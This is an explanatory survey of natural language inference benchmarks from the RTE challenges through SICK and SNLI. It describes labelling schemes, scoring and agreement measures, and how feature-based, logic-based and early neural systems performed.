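# Natural language inference benchmarks and the shift from feature-based recognisers of textual entailment to end-to-end neural networks

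## What is natural language inference, and how is it scored?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one short text, the hypothesis, is true, taking another, the premise, as given. The premise might be a photo caption such as "Two dogs are running through a field." The label is entailment if the hypothesis is very likely true given the premise, contradiction if it is very likely false, and neutral if the premise does not settle which.

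| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment | Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors. |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral | The dogs may be young and there may be a stick, but the caption mentions neither. |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction | The dogs cannot run and sit at once. |

The example comes from the instructions given to the crowd workers who wrote the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), a collection of about 570,000 such pairs introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). From 2005, research groups had entered their programs in a series of public challenges on the same task, under the name recognising textual entailment (RTE). The challenges at first used two labels instead of three. The RTE literature calls the premise the "text".

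### A test of understanding

*Entailment, Intensionality and Text Understanding* (Condoravdi, Crouch and colleagues, 2003) proposed measuring how well a program understands text by how well it detects entailment and contradiction. Its example is a pair of reports of a suicide bombing in Najaf, one listing no civilian deaths and the other listing two. Anyone who understands both reports can see that they conflict, so a program that misses the conflict cannot have understood them.

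They claimed only that the skill is necessary for understanding. A person who understands a text also knows what the world would have to be like for it to be true, and comparing texts with other texts does not measure that directly. They also worried that the skill might be only a symptom of understanding. Curing measles clears up the spots, but clear skin is a poor measure of a cure if somebody can bleach the spots off. In response, they appealed to the intuition that drawing inferences seems to be part of understanding, and to logic, which links proofs that one expression follows from another to models of the world that make both true. This is a reasonable defence of the skill, but it gives weaker support for crediting a program with understanding if it reaches the right labels by some other route.

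Chatzikyriakidis, Cooper and colleagues quote a stronger claim, from 1996, that the ability to draw inferences is "centrally constitutive" of semantic competence, so the best way to test a language system's grasp of meaning is to test its inferences. Drawing inferences takes many kinds of knowledge. In their SNLI slides, *A large annotated corpus of entailments and contradictions*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues list some of what a program needs to know: whether jeans are pants, whether "most" implies "some", whether managing to do a thing implies doing it, and which phrases refer to the same object. They leave out only grounding, the connection between words and the things they stand for.

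Entailment also matters in practical applications because the same fact can be worded in many ways. A question-answering program has to recognise that a news item about "The Scream" by Edvard Munch supports the answer "Edvard Munch painted 'The Scream'", and a summarising program can drop a sentence that other sentences already entail. Researchers had tested their inference methods separately in each application, which made the methods hard to compare. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2006) proposed entailment as one generic test across these applications in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*. Their challenge, RTE-1, ran in 2005 with support from PASCAL, a European research network.

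### Textual and logical entailment

In formal semantics, a text entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world in which the text is true. The RTE-1 organisers used a looser definition, under which a text entails a hypothesis if, typically, a person reading the text would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. That wording dates from the 2006 version of their paper. The 2005 version, in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment*, instead requires that people would typically interpret the hypothesis as following from the text, though its guidelines already counted very probable inferences as entailments. Both versions assume an ordinary command of the language and common background knowledge. Both also treat entailment as one-directional. For example, "two dogs are in a field" entails "animals are outdoors", but the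 reverse does not hold.

The logical and textual definitions often agree. Under both, "iTunes has seen strong sales in Europe" entails "there are strong sales for iTunes in Europe". They disagree on pair 1586 of RTE-1, whose premise is that Yemen is an Arab, Islamic and independent sovereign state and whose hypothesis is that Yemen's national language is Arabic. The premise does not logically entail the hypothesis, because an Arab state could have adopted another national language. The RTE-1 answer is nevertheless "True", because a reader who knows something about Arab states would readily draw the conclusion. In another pair, the premise is that a shootout in May 1993 killed a cardinal. The annotators accepted that he died in 1993, although he could have been wounded in the shootout and died of his injuries in 1994.

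The guidelines allowed annotators to assume, as background knowledge, that a company has a chief executive, but not the price that Yahoo paid for the firm Overture. Dagan and colleagues noticed a harder problem with the Yemen pair. A judge may not assume that Yemen's national language is Arabic, because that is the claim being judged, but could fairly assume it when deciding whether somebody who grew up in Yemen speaks Arabic. Acceptable background knowledge therefore varies with the hypothesis, and no fixed list of permitted facts could settle every case. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch were among those who objected to the definition early on. They wanted to keep entailment separate from what a speaker merely implies and from general world knowledge.

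### From two labels to three

RTE-1 had two answers, "True" and "False". "False" covered both hypotheses that the text shows to be false and hypotheses that it neither confirms nor contradicts. In one pair, the text describes a politician attending a ceremony in Washington to commemorate the Normandy landings, and the hypothesis places Washington in Normandy. In another, the hypothesis is a garbled translation in which the economy created jobs "after disappointing" the previous month's figure. Dagan and colleagues considered the first hypothesis false and the second unknown, but a program received the same credit for answering "False" to either.

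The older FraCaS problems, which a consortium of linguists wrote in the mid-1990s, distinguished the two. Each problem pairs one or more premises with a question, and most have the answer "Yes", "No" or "Don't know". In *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, MacCartney counts 346 problems, of which 180 have a plain "Yes", 94 "Don't know" and 31 "No"; the other 41 have more complicated answers or none of the standard ones. Many depend on small words such as "some" and "no". If some delegates finished a survey on time, then some delegates finished it, but if no delegate finished a report on time, the answer to whether no delegate finished it is "Don't know", because some may have finished late.

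Participants at the RTE-1 workshop also discussed adding a third value, "Unknown", to the challenge. The organisers recorded the proposal and wondered whether even three values would be enough for such a fuzzy relation. In 2007 the third challenge, RTE-3, kept two answers for its main task but added an optional pilot, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, with the answers "YES", "NO" and "UNKNOWN" (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007, *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*).

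The pilot described in *Contradictions and Justifications* (Voorhees, 2008) used the same 800 test pairs as the main task and kept the 410 "YES" answers unchanged. Two assessors independently labelled every pair, and institute staff resolved their disagreements on the other 390. A pair counted as a contradiction if a person would most likely conclude that the text and the hypothesis could not both be true, the same "most likely" standard used to define entailment. Of the 390 pairs, 318 were labelled unknown and 72 contradictions. The programs correctly identified about 12% of the contradictions, compared with half of the entailments. According to the Stanford NLP Group, the next challenge, RTE-4, adopted the three-way evaluation. SNLI has the same three categories, called entailment, neutral and contradiction, in nearly equal numbers because each worker had to write one hypothesis of each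 kind.

### One event or two

Once contradiction and neutral are separate labels, the correct label can depend on whether the premise and the hypothesis concern the same event, which makes labelling more difficult. With only two labels this hardly matters, because a hypothesis that the premise does not support is labelled "no entailment" whether or not it concerns the same event.

The premise "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and the hypothesis "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if they describe the same sinking. If they describe two different boats, both can be true and the label is neutral. The wording doesn't settle which reading is right. Bowman and colleagues considered two blanket rules and found problems with both. If annotators never assume that the sentences describe the same event, contradictions nearly disappear from ordinary text, leaving only those between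 broad universal claims. If they always assume it, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", since a single event cannot be both. Entailment has a similar problem, because a tourist who visited New York visited "the city" only if that city is New York.

de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, looked for a rule closer to what readers do. They set aside the strict logical definition, on which two sentences contradict each other only if no possible world makes both true, and counted two sentences as contradictory when they are extremely unlikely to be true together. On that standard "Sally sold a boat to John" contradicts "John sold a boat to Sally", even though each could have sold the other a boat. They also had annotators assume that matching noun phrases refer to the same thing unless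 there is clear evidence against it.

Deciding whether two sentences contradict each other still takes some general knowledge. A report that President Kennedy was assassinated in Texas contradicts one that says he was assassinated in Washington, because he could die only once. Two reports of attacks on Iraqi convoys that give different days, places and death tolls probably describe two attacks, since such attacks were common at the time. SNLI avoids much of this problem by having both sentences describe the same photo.

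### Splits, accuracy and agreement

An NLI benchmark is a fixed collection of pairs, each with a gold label, the answer that counts as correct. Its makers divide the pairs into a training set, from which a program learns, and a test set, on which researchers score it. They usually include a development set as well, so that researchers can adjust the program without tuning it to the test set. RTE-1 had 567 development pairs and 800 test pairs. SNLI has 550,152 training pairs and 10,000 each for development and testing. Bowman and colleagues kept each photo caption within one of the three sets, so no test caption appears in the training data.

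The usual score is accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the program's label matches the gold label. Accuracy means little without a comparison, and the simplest is the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common label. The baseline is 50% on RTE-1, which has equal numbers of "True" and "False", and about a third on SNLI, which has three labels. Merging SNLI's neutral and contradiction labels into a single "no entailment" label raises the baseline to 66%, so 70% accuracy would be only slightly above it instead of far above it. Beating the baseline can be hard. In the RTE-3 pilot, eight of the twelve entries scored below the 51% that a program would have achieved by always answering "YES".

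Accuracy also varies more by chance on a smaller test set. Random guessing on 800 balanced pairs gives an accuracy with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 800), or about 1.8 percentage points. Dagan and colleagues therefore treated a score above 53.5%, roughly two standard deviations above 50%, as better than chance at the 5% significance level.

Gold labels come from people, and people sometimes disagree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two annotators who tossed coins would still agree on half of a balanced two-label set. Kappa corrects for this:

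κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The RTE-1 annotators agreed on about 80% of pairs, which gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. For RTE-3, Giampiccolo and colleagues report 87.8% agreement and an average kappa of 0.75. With three equally common labels, chance agreement falls to a third, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.7. SNLI has an overall kappa of 0.70, calculated using Fleiss's version for more than two annotators.

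### Features, embeddings and end-to-end training

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Older NLI classifiers work from features, which are measured properties of the sentence pair that the designers expect to be informative, rather than from the sentences directly. The program turns each pair into a list of feature values. For each label, a simple linear classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results, then picks the label with the highest total. Training means finding weights that give the right answers on the training set.

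An obvious feature is word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. It does badly on the example of the dogs in the field. The entailed hypothesis, "There are animals outdoors", shares only one word in four with the caption, while the contradictory one shares two in seven and the neutral one about puppies and a stick shares three in eight. A designer might therefore add a dictionary feature recording that dogs are animals, or use a parser, which works out a sentence's grammatical structure. A lexicalised classifier also has features for particular words and word pairs, such as "running" in the premise with "sitting" in the hypothesis. If that pair occurs often in contradictions, training gives it a weight in favour of contradiction. Most word pairs are rare, however, so a classifier needs many examples to learn useful weights for them.

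Word embeddings partly address this rarity. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, learned from large amounts of text so that words with similar uses have similar lists. "Dogs" and "puppies" have similar embeddings, so what a program learns about one partly carries over to the other. But inference often depends on more than similarity, since "dogs" and "cats" also have similar embeddings even though a dog is not a cat. When SNLI appeared, Bowman and colleagues still considered it unclear whether such representations could be trained to support the full range of logical and commonsense inference.

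An end-to-end neural network takes the words of both sentences, usually as embeddings, and computes a score for each label through layers of arithmetic. During training, an algorithm compares the scores with the gold label and adjusts the numbers in all the layers to reduce the error. In a feature-based recogniser, training on the entailment pairs typically sets only the final weights and leaves the parser and the dictionary unchanged. "End-to-end" means that a single training process covers every step from words to label, with no hand-designed features in between. The designers still choose the shape of the network and the data, and the embeddings may have been trained beforehand on other text.

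## How did feature-based recognisers of textual entailment work, and how well did they do?

From 2005 to 2014, most of the leading programs for natural language inference were feature-based recognisers. They mostly measured how much of the hypothesis the premise covered. Some researchers instead translated both texts into logic and searched for a proof. Seven RTE challenges and a 2014 competition on a larger dataset, SICK, tested these approaches. No program did much better than chance in RTE-1, but by RTE-3 one program answered four in five pairs correctly.

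### Where the pairs came from

The RTE organisers wanted pairs that resembled the decisions real applications require. For RTE-1, Dagan and colleagues had annotators collect pairs in seven settings: question answering, information extraction, information retrieval, machine translation, paraphrasing, reading comprehension and the comparison of news reports on the same story. In the question-answering setting, an annotator took a question such as "Who is Ariel Sharon?", used a web-based question-answering program to find a passage, and turned the question and its answer into the hypothesis "Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister". Information extraction means pulling facts of a fixed type, such as killings, out of text. In that setting, annotators paired a report that guerrillas killed a peasant in the city of Flores with the hypothesis "Guerrillas killed a civilian".

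Mistakes made by programs were a good source of false hypotheses. One paraphrasing program had learned the rule that if X was found in Y, then Y contains X. The annotators applied this rule to a sentence about a girl found in Drummondville and marked the result, "Drummondville contains the girl", as False.

A second judge labelled each pair without seeing where it came from. The organisers discarded the 20% of pairs on which the two judges disagreed, and one organiser removed another 13% of the original pairs because they seemed controversial. Three participating groups relabelled some or all of the remaining pairs by hand and agreed with the gold labels 91% to 96% of the time, far more often than any program in the challenge did.

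The annotators also tried to keep simple word overlap from giving away the answer, but they overcorrected, so False answers outnumbered True ones among pairs with very high overlap. Several groups noticed this, and it affected the design or performance of their programs.

Bar-Haim, Dagan and colleagues report in *The second pascal recognising textual entailment challenge* that RTE-2, in 2006, based its pairs mostly on the outputs of actual systems to make them more realistic. It reduced the settings to question answering, information extraction, information retrieval and summarisation, and RTE-3 kept these four, with 200 test pairs from each. For many of RTE-3's summarisation pairs, annotators picked two sentences with many words in common from reports of the same event, then cut pieces from one until the other entailed it. Giampiccolo and colleagues acknowledged that the mix of examples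 was largely arbitrary because they were picked by hand. An RTE score is therefore a poor guide to how often a program would be right inside a search engine or a summariser.

### Counting shared words

A recogniser usually begins by splitting both texts into words, marking each word's part of speech, and reducing words to a stem or dictionary form, so that "painted" and "painting" both become "paint". Many recognisers also run a parser and a tool that picks out the names of people, places and companies. Mistakes in these steps carry over into every later step.

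The simplest feature is word overlap, the share of hypothesis words found in the premise. One RTE-1 premise describes the recovery of Norway's most famous painting, "The Scream" by Edvard Munch. Four of the five words in the hypothesis, "Edvard Munch painted 'The Scream'", occur in the premise, which gives a score of 0.80. Stemming matches "painted" with "painting" and raises the score to 1.

The garbled translation from RTE-1 is harder. Its premise begins "The economy created 228,000 new jobs" and continues "after a disappointing 112,000 in June". The hypothesis is "The economy created 228,000 jobs after dissapointing the 112,000 of June". Nine of its eleven words occur in the premise, counting "the" both times, and the other two are "of" and the misspelt "dissapointing". Correcting the spelling raises the score to ten of eleven, or 0.91, but the gold label is False.

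The table adds two more RTE-1 pairs. In one, the statement that iTunes software has had strong sales in Europe entails "Strong sales for iTunes in Europe". In the other, the statement that Time Warner is the world's largest media and Internet company does not entail "Time Warner is the world's largest company". The last column counts pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words, ignoring punctuation.

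| Hypothesis | Gold label | Words as written | After stemming and spelling correction | Neighbouring word pairs, after the same corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munch | True | 4/5 = 0.80 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| iTunes | True | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 228,000 jobs | False | 9/11 = 0.82 | 10/11 = 0.91 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Time Warner | False | 7/7 = 1.00 | 7/7 = 1.00 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

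No cut-off in any column separates the true hypotheses from the false ones. A common refinement gives rare words more weight than frequent ones, but it makes the problem worse here because the only unmatched word in the corrected jobs hypothesis is "of", which would then have almost no weight.

In RTE-1, Diana Pérez and Enrique Alfonseca used a more elaborate overlap score, described in the PASCAL workshop proceedings. They chose BLEU, a formula for grading machine translations that combines matches of single words with matches of two-, three- and four-word sequences. Their program answered True whenever the score exceeded 0.157, the cut-off that worked best on the development pairs. Even on the development pairs, it was right on 77% of those from comparable news reports but only 41% of those from question answering. It was right on 49.5% of the test set.

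Another measure is edit distance, the smallest total penalty for the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the premise into the hypothesis. Getting from "Guerrillas killed a peasant in the city of Flores" to "Guerrillas killed a civilian" takes five deletions and one replacement. Deletions should carry a small penalty, because a hypothesis may leave out detail, while insertions should carry a large one, because they add information that the premise may not support. Milen Kouylekov and Bernardo Magnini, who applied the idea to parse trees, scored 55.9% in RTE-1. The Time Warner pair shows a weakness of small deletion penalties, since removing just "media and Internet" makes a true statement false.

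### Dictionaries, paraphrase rules and parse trees

The cost of replacing "peasant" with "civilian" should depend on what the words mean, which most recognisers looked up in WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms and links each group to broader and narrower terms. The direction of these links matters because "A woman is cutting a lemon" entails "A woman is cutting a fruit", but not the reverse. Databases of paraphrase rules cover longer expressions in a similar way. DIRT, a widely used one, contains rules learned statistically from large amounts of text, and these can fail in the same way as the rule about the girl in Drummondville.

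Parse trees help when the words match but their relations differ. A dependency parser links each word to the word it depends on. In the premise about jobs, "disappointing" describes the figure 112,000. In the hypothesis it is a verb, with the economy as its subject and 112,000 as its object. A recogniser that aligns the two trees, matching links as well as words, can detect the difference if the parser analyses the ungrammatical hypothesis correctly. Alignment gave modest results when used largely on its own. *Normalized alignment of dependency trees for detecting textual entailment* (2006) reports 60% accuracy on RTE-2 and concludes that a robust system would probably need other sources of information too.

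Lucy Vanderwende and colleagues at Microsoft Research went through the RTE-1 test pairs by hand to estimate how many an ideal program could settle from syntax alone. They found that it could settle 37%, or 49% with the help of a thesaurus. If the program guessed on the rest, it would score about 37 + 63/2 = 68% with syntax alone and 49 + 51/2 = 75% with the thesaurus as well. The actual programs in RTE-1 scored well below both figures, so they were making mistakes even on pairs that did not require knowledge of the world.

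### From measurements to an answer

A recogniser with one feature needed only a threshold, but for one with several features, the designers trained a classifier on the development pairs. Many used a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to the features, such as whether the overlap exceeds 0.7 and whether the names match, and gives an answer at the end of each branch.

Courtney Corley and Rada Mihalcea trained a decision tree on little more than word overlap. They did not enter it in RTE-1, but its accuracy was close to that of the best entries that answered every pair. Dagan and colleagues report it as 58%, while the earlier workshop version of their overview gives 56.8%. Most entries scored between 50% and 60%. The best two that answered every pair, both built on statistical relations between words, got 58.6%. Some programs recognised only 10% to 30% of the true entailments but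 offset this by doing well on the false ones.

The high scores came mainly from pairs taken from comparable news reports, where accuracy reached 87%, probably because two similar sentences about the same event usually mean the same thing. Some entries scored above chance overall only because they did well on these pairs.

### Searching for a proof

Six groups in RTE-1 used logical inference. A typical logical system parses both texts, translates them into formulas, adds background knowledge, and asks a theorem prover whether the hypothesis follows. For the guerrillas, the premise becomes a claim that there are an x and a y such that x is a guerrilla, y is a peasant and x killed y:

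∃x ∃y (guerrilla(x) ∧ peasant(y) ∧ killed(x, y))

The hypothesis is the same formula with civilian(y) in place of peasant(y). The prover cannot derive the hypothesis from the text unless it is also given the rule that all peasants are civilians, ∀y (peasant(y) → civilian(y)).

A prover can distinguish sentences that use the same words in a different order, because "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" become different formulas if the parser analyses both correctly. But a single missing rule can block a proof, and the failure doesn't show whether the hypothesis is unsupported or the knowledge base is incomplete. Proof is a stricter standard than RTE's, which requires only that the hypothesis is most likely true. Useful rules are also often not strictly true, since a peasant may have joined an army.

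Johan Bos and Katja Markert submitted two runs to RTE-1 that show how little logic helped at first. One run used only word overlap and scored 55.5%. The other added WordNet, world knowledge and logical inference and scored 56.3%, a gain of six pairs out of 800, which could easily be due to chance.

For RTE-2, Bos and Markert (2006) kept the logic but stopped relying on proofs alone. In *When logical inference helps determining textual entailment (and when it doesn't)*, they also gave a decision tree evidence from a model builder, a program that constructs a small imaginary situation in which a formula is true. If a situation that makes the text true needs hardly any additions to make the hypothesis true as well, the hypothesis probably adds little new information. This gives the classifier a number to weigh alongside overlap, even when there is no proof.

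### Natural logic

Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning at Stanford used natural logic, which draws inferences directly from sentences without translating them into formulas. Their system lists the edits that turn the premise into the hypothesis, then determines whether each edit produces an expression that is broader than the old one, narrower, equivalent or incompatible. Replacing "dogs" with "animals" makes the expression broader, and so does deleting an adjective.

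Whether an edit is safe, meaning that it preserves truth, depends on the words around it. After "some", replacing a term with a broader one is safe, so "some dogs are running" entails "some animals are running". After "no", only a narrower term is safe. "No delegate finished the report" therefore entails "No Danish delegate finished the report on time", because "Danish" and "on time" both narrow what "no" applies to. A word-overlap count scores this valid inference at only 0.63, because five of the hypothesis's eight words appear in the premise. If every edit in the list is safe, the premise entails the hypothesis.

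The approach could also reject the Time Warner pair, because deleting "media and Internet" broadens the class of companies, and the largest company in a small class may not be the largest in a broader one. It helps little with pairs like the one about Yemen and Arabic, which require knowledge about Arab states that a short series of edits can't supply. A Stanford team that included both researchers used natural logic in RTE-3, and its two runs scored 60.5% and 63.6%.

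### RTE-3 and the 80% system

Twenty-six teams entered RTE-3. Their best runs scored between 49% and 80%, with most between 59% and 66%. One entry, by Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos, used only part-of-speech tags and measures of string similarity between the two texts. It scored 62%, and many programs with parsers and large dictionaries did no better.

Average accuracy ranged from 71% on question answering to 52% on information extraction. In the text of one information-extraction pair, a digital rights group has asked Italy's government to investigate Sony, and the hypothesis is "Italy's government investigates Sony". The words match almost perfectly, but the text doesn't entail the hypothesis because the government has only been asked to investigate.

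At least seven entries used some form of logical inference, with very uneven results. Chitta Baral's team scored just under 50%. Marta Tatu and Dan Moldovan came second overall with 72%, using a prover backed by a detailed treatment of people's names and a large knowledge base derived from WordNet. An entry using an earlier version of the same prover, COGEX, had scored 55% in RTE-1. The two test sets differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the second-place result shows that a prover could do well if it had enough knowledge.

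The 80% result came from *A Discourse Commitment-Based Framework for Recognizing Textual Entailment* (Hickl and Bensley, 2007). Hickl and Bensley, of the Texas company Language Computer Corporation, expected direct comparison of the two texts to fail as premises grew longer. Their program therefore first rewrote each text as a list of discourse commitments, which are short statements that the text's author is committed to.

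One premise mentions a ship named for Harriet Lane, niece of President James Buchanan, who served as Buchanan's White House hostess. The program extracted 30 commitments from this sentence. Some came from splitting up lists and turning asides into separate sentences, such as "Harriet Lane was the niece of President James Buchanan". Others came from a tool that recognises relations such as employment and kinship. The program also worked out which phrases refer to the same person and swapped them for one another, which gave "Harriet Lane served at the White House". This differs from the hypothesis "Harriet Lane worked at the White House" only in its verb. For another hypothesis, "Harriet Lane owned a Revenue Cutter", the program extracted nothing about ownership, only that the ship bore her name.

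Next, the program looked for the premise commitment that best matched each hypothesis commitment. It gave every pair of words, i from the premise and j from the hypothesis, a score sᵢⱼ for how likely they were to correspond, based on spelling, WordNet, types of name and word statistics. It then chose the set of word pairs with the highest total score, Σ sᵢⱼ, allowing each hypothesis word at most one partner. To train this step, Hickl and Bensley marked the correct word pairings by hand in all 800 development pairs. A match counted only if each commitment was the other's best match. If the program found no such match for any hypothesis commitment, it answered NO.

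A decision tree then predicted whether the selected pair of commitments showed entailment. Its features included the longest string the two had in common, the number of unmatched phrases, and whether matching names had the same role in the sentence. If the tree predicted entailment, a separate detector checked whether any other commitment in the premise contradicted the hypothesis. If not, the program tried the next most likely pair. The contradiction check raised accuracy only from 78.7% to 80.4%.

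Giampiccolo and colleagues cited this entry's large corpus of entailment examples to show that big resources were still crucial. The corpus had a smaller role than that suggests. It contained 100,000 hand-crafted pairs, which supplied word statistics for the matching step, but Hickl and Bensley trained the decision tree of the official entry on only the 800 development pairs. They later tried larger training sets:

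| Training pairs | Accuracy on the RTE-3 test set |
|---|---|
| 800 | 80.4% |
| 10,000 | 81.5% |
| 25,000 | 82.3% |
| 50,000 | 81.3% |
| 100,000 | 80.5% |

The differences are too small to mean much on 800 test pairs. The company's RTE-2 system had relied more heavily on a large training set. According to *Recognizing Textual Entailment with LCC´s GROUNDHOG System* (2007), it learned from 200,000 examples extracted from news text and classified more than 75% of the pairs correctly. Hickl and Bensley suggested that commitments might make so many examples unnecessary. This is plausible, but they reported no run without commitments, so we can't tell how much commitments contributed to the score.

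The company had also supplied question-answering and information-extraction programs that the RTE-3 organisers used in preparing the data. This might have given its entry an advantage, though the entry scored lowest on the information-extraction pairs, at 67.5%, compared with 90% on the question-answering pairs.

### RTE-4 to RTE-7

Scores in later challenges did not improve on the 80%. RTE-4, in 2008, had 1,000 test pairs, and Language Computer Corporation again had the best score on the two-label task, with 74.6% (NIST, *RTE Track Results (2-Way Task)*). The best three-label accuracy was 68.5%. RTE-5 kept the isolated pairs but added a pilot in which programs searched a set of documents for every sentence that entailed a hypothesis. A version of that search became the main task in RTE-6 (Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues, *The Sixth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*). Only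 945 of the 19,972 candidate sentences in its test set were entailments, so a program that always answered no would have been 95% accurate. The organisers therefore used the F-measure, which combines the share of a program's positive answers that are correct with the share of all entailments that it finds. The best program scored 48.0 out of 100, with 69% of its positive answers correct but only 37% of the entailments found. The top score in RTE-7 was also 48.0, compared with 37.4 for simply taking a search engine's first five results (Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues, *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*). By then two groups were using EDITS, an open-source package based on edit distance. The Excitement Open Platform, also open-source, later brought several kinds of recogniser together.

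### SICK

RTE pairs mix problems of grammar and meaning with names, dates and facts about the world. Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014), in *SemEval-2014 Task 1*, wanted to test how programs combine word meanings into sentence meaning without requiring encyclopaedic knowledge. They built SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge), which has about 10,000 pairs with the same three labels as SNLI.

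They started from 1,500 pairs of sentences describing photos and short videos. They simplified the sentences, removing names, dates and numbers, and then varied each one in up to three ways. For "A sea turtle is hunting for fish", they wrote one sentence with a similar meaning ("A sea turtle is hunting for food"), one with an opposed meaning ("A sea turtle is not hunting for fish"), and one that reuses most of the words to say something else ("A fish is hunting for a turtle in the sea"). They paired the two simplified sentences with each other and with all the variants, which gave up to 13 pairs per original pair, and added some pairs of unrelated sentences. Ten crowd workers judged each pair, and the majority judgement became the gold label.

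Eighteen teams entered the SICK entailment task. The median score was 77%, compared with medians of 56% to 62% in the first five RTE challenges. SICK was easier, as Marelli and colleagues concluded, though part of the gap comes from its uneven labels, since always answering "neutral" scores 56.7%.

The winner was Illinois-LH, at 84.6%. Lai and Hockenmaier (2014), in *Illinois-LH*, describe a linear classifier with 137 features. Many of these measure similarity between phrases, calculated from a collection of 31,783 photos with five captions each. Lai and Hockenmaier treated the meaning of a phrase as the set of photos it describes, and measured how far two such sets coincide:

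similarity(x, y) = max(0, log[P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))] / −log P(x, y))

P(x) is the share of photos that x describes, and P(x, y) is the share that both phrases describe. Suppose that, out of 10,000 photos, 1,000 show somebody sitting, 100 show somebody eating lunch and 80 show both. That is eight times the 10 expected by chance, and the formula gives log 8 / −log 0.008, or about 0.43. The score is 0 for phrases that coincide no more often than chance and 1 for phrases that always describe the same photos. "Girl" and "child" score about 0.5.

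Other features count matching words, look for "not", "no" or "nobody", and compare the phrases left over once the program has matched identical words. An antonym feature checks these leftover phrases against a list learned from SICK's training pairs. The list contains phrases that often appeared opposite each other in contradictory or neutral sentence pairs but never in entailed ones. It includes ordinary opposites such as "sit" and "stand", but also "cat" and "dog".

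Lai and Hockenmaier trained separate classifiers on subsets of the features and tested them on trial data. Every row below except the first includes word overlap.

| Features | All pairs | Neutral | Entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation words only | 61.0% | 85.4% | 0% | 86.4% |
| Word overlap | 65.0% | 82.9% | 63.8% | 0% |
| With antonyms | 71.0% | 83.6% | 82.6% | 0% |
| With leftover phrases | 75.8% | 90.4% | 66.6% | 37.8% |
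| With both kinds of phrase similarity | 77.0% | 85.4% | 68.7% | 60.8% |
| All features | 84.2% | 86.5% | 83.3% | 77.0% |

Phrase similarity improved overall accuracy the most, but a check for three negation words caught 86.4% of the contradictions, more than the full system did, because SICK's contradictions were often made by adding "not". The antonym feature didn't help detect contradictions. It helped detect entailment, because if two SICK sentences share most of their words and contain no listed opposites, one probably entails the other.

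Marelli and colleagues called such features brittle and said that later versions of the data should control for them. If the recipe had also put "not" into sentences with rearranged words, the negation check would have stopped working. The 84.6% therefore partly measures how well the features fitted the way SICK was built.

Systems with more principled accounts of sentence meaning generally scored lower. Beltagy, Roller and colleagues (2014), in *UTexas*, combined logic with word similarity in a probabilistic logic, whose rules can be likely instead of certain. This directly addresses the problem with peasants and civilians, but the system scored 73.2%. The Meaning Factory, which also used logic alongside other features, scored 81.6%.

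### Too few examples for a neural network

Neural networks that could process sentences already existed, but the RTE and SICK training sets were too small for an end-to-end network to compete with feature-based recognisers, probably because such a network has to learn so many weights. Illinois-LH had nearly 5,000 training pairs and needed only about 400 weights, one per feature for each of three labels. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes a sentence word by word and carries a memory forward. A small one, with 100 numbers for each word and 100 for its memory, has 4 × 100 × (100 + 100 + 1) = 80,400 weights, not counting the word embeddings or the final classifier. With so many weights and so few pairs, many settings of the weights fit the training labels perfectly, but most of them fail on new sentences.

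Each True-or-False label also carries at most one bit of information, so the 800 RTE-3 development pairs supply at most 800 bits. That is too little to teach a network English vocabulary and grammar in addition to the effects of words like "no" and "largest". Most word pairs that matter, such as "peasant" and "civilian", appear at most once in a set of that size. Pretrained embeddings help only partly, because words with similar embeddings need not entail each other.

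Feature-based recognisers got most of this knowledge from sources other than the labelled pairs. Lexicographers had written WordNet, linguists had annotated the sentences used to train the parsers, and Illinois-LH drew on nearly 160,000 photo captions. The classifier only had to learn from the labelled pairs how to weigh the resulting features. This fits Hickl and Bensley's finding that accuracy hardly changed between 800 and 100,000 training pairs. A network that had to learn the same things from labelled pairs needed far more of them, and the networks that later did well on RTE data had first trained on much larger collections.

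## What did the SNLI corpus change?

SNLI gave researchers enough human-written sentence pairs to train an end-to-end neural network on natural language inference. Its training set has 550,152 pairs, compared with 4,500 in SICK and 800 in RTE-3. When Bowman and colleagues presented the corpus in September 2015, their best neural network still scored slightly lower than a feature-based classifier, 77.6% against 78.2%.

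Larger collections already existed, but programs had labelled them. The Denotation Graph, for example, has 728,000 pairs that match photo captions with short phrases, and its labels contain many mistakes. Bowman (2016) used it anyway in *Modeling Natural Language Semantics in Learned Representations*, training a network on SICK's 4,500 pairs plus 600,000 from the Denotation Graph. To simplify the task, Bowman substituted a single word for any phrase that appeared in both sentences. The network scored 76.9% on SICK, well below the 84.6% of Illinois-LH. On a sample of pairs that differed in several places, it scored 64%, less than the 68% it would have scored by always answering "neutral".

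### Captions without photos

The premises came from Flickr30k, a collection of photo captions that Illinois-LH had also used. Crowd workers had written the captions for an earlier project, describing fairly literally what was in photos posted on Flickr. A photographer's own caption, such as "Our trip to the Olympic Peninsula", would be much harder to draw inferences from.

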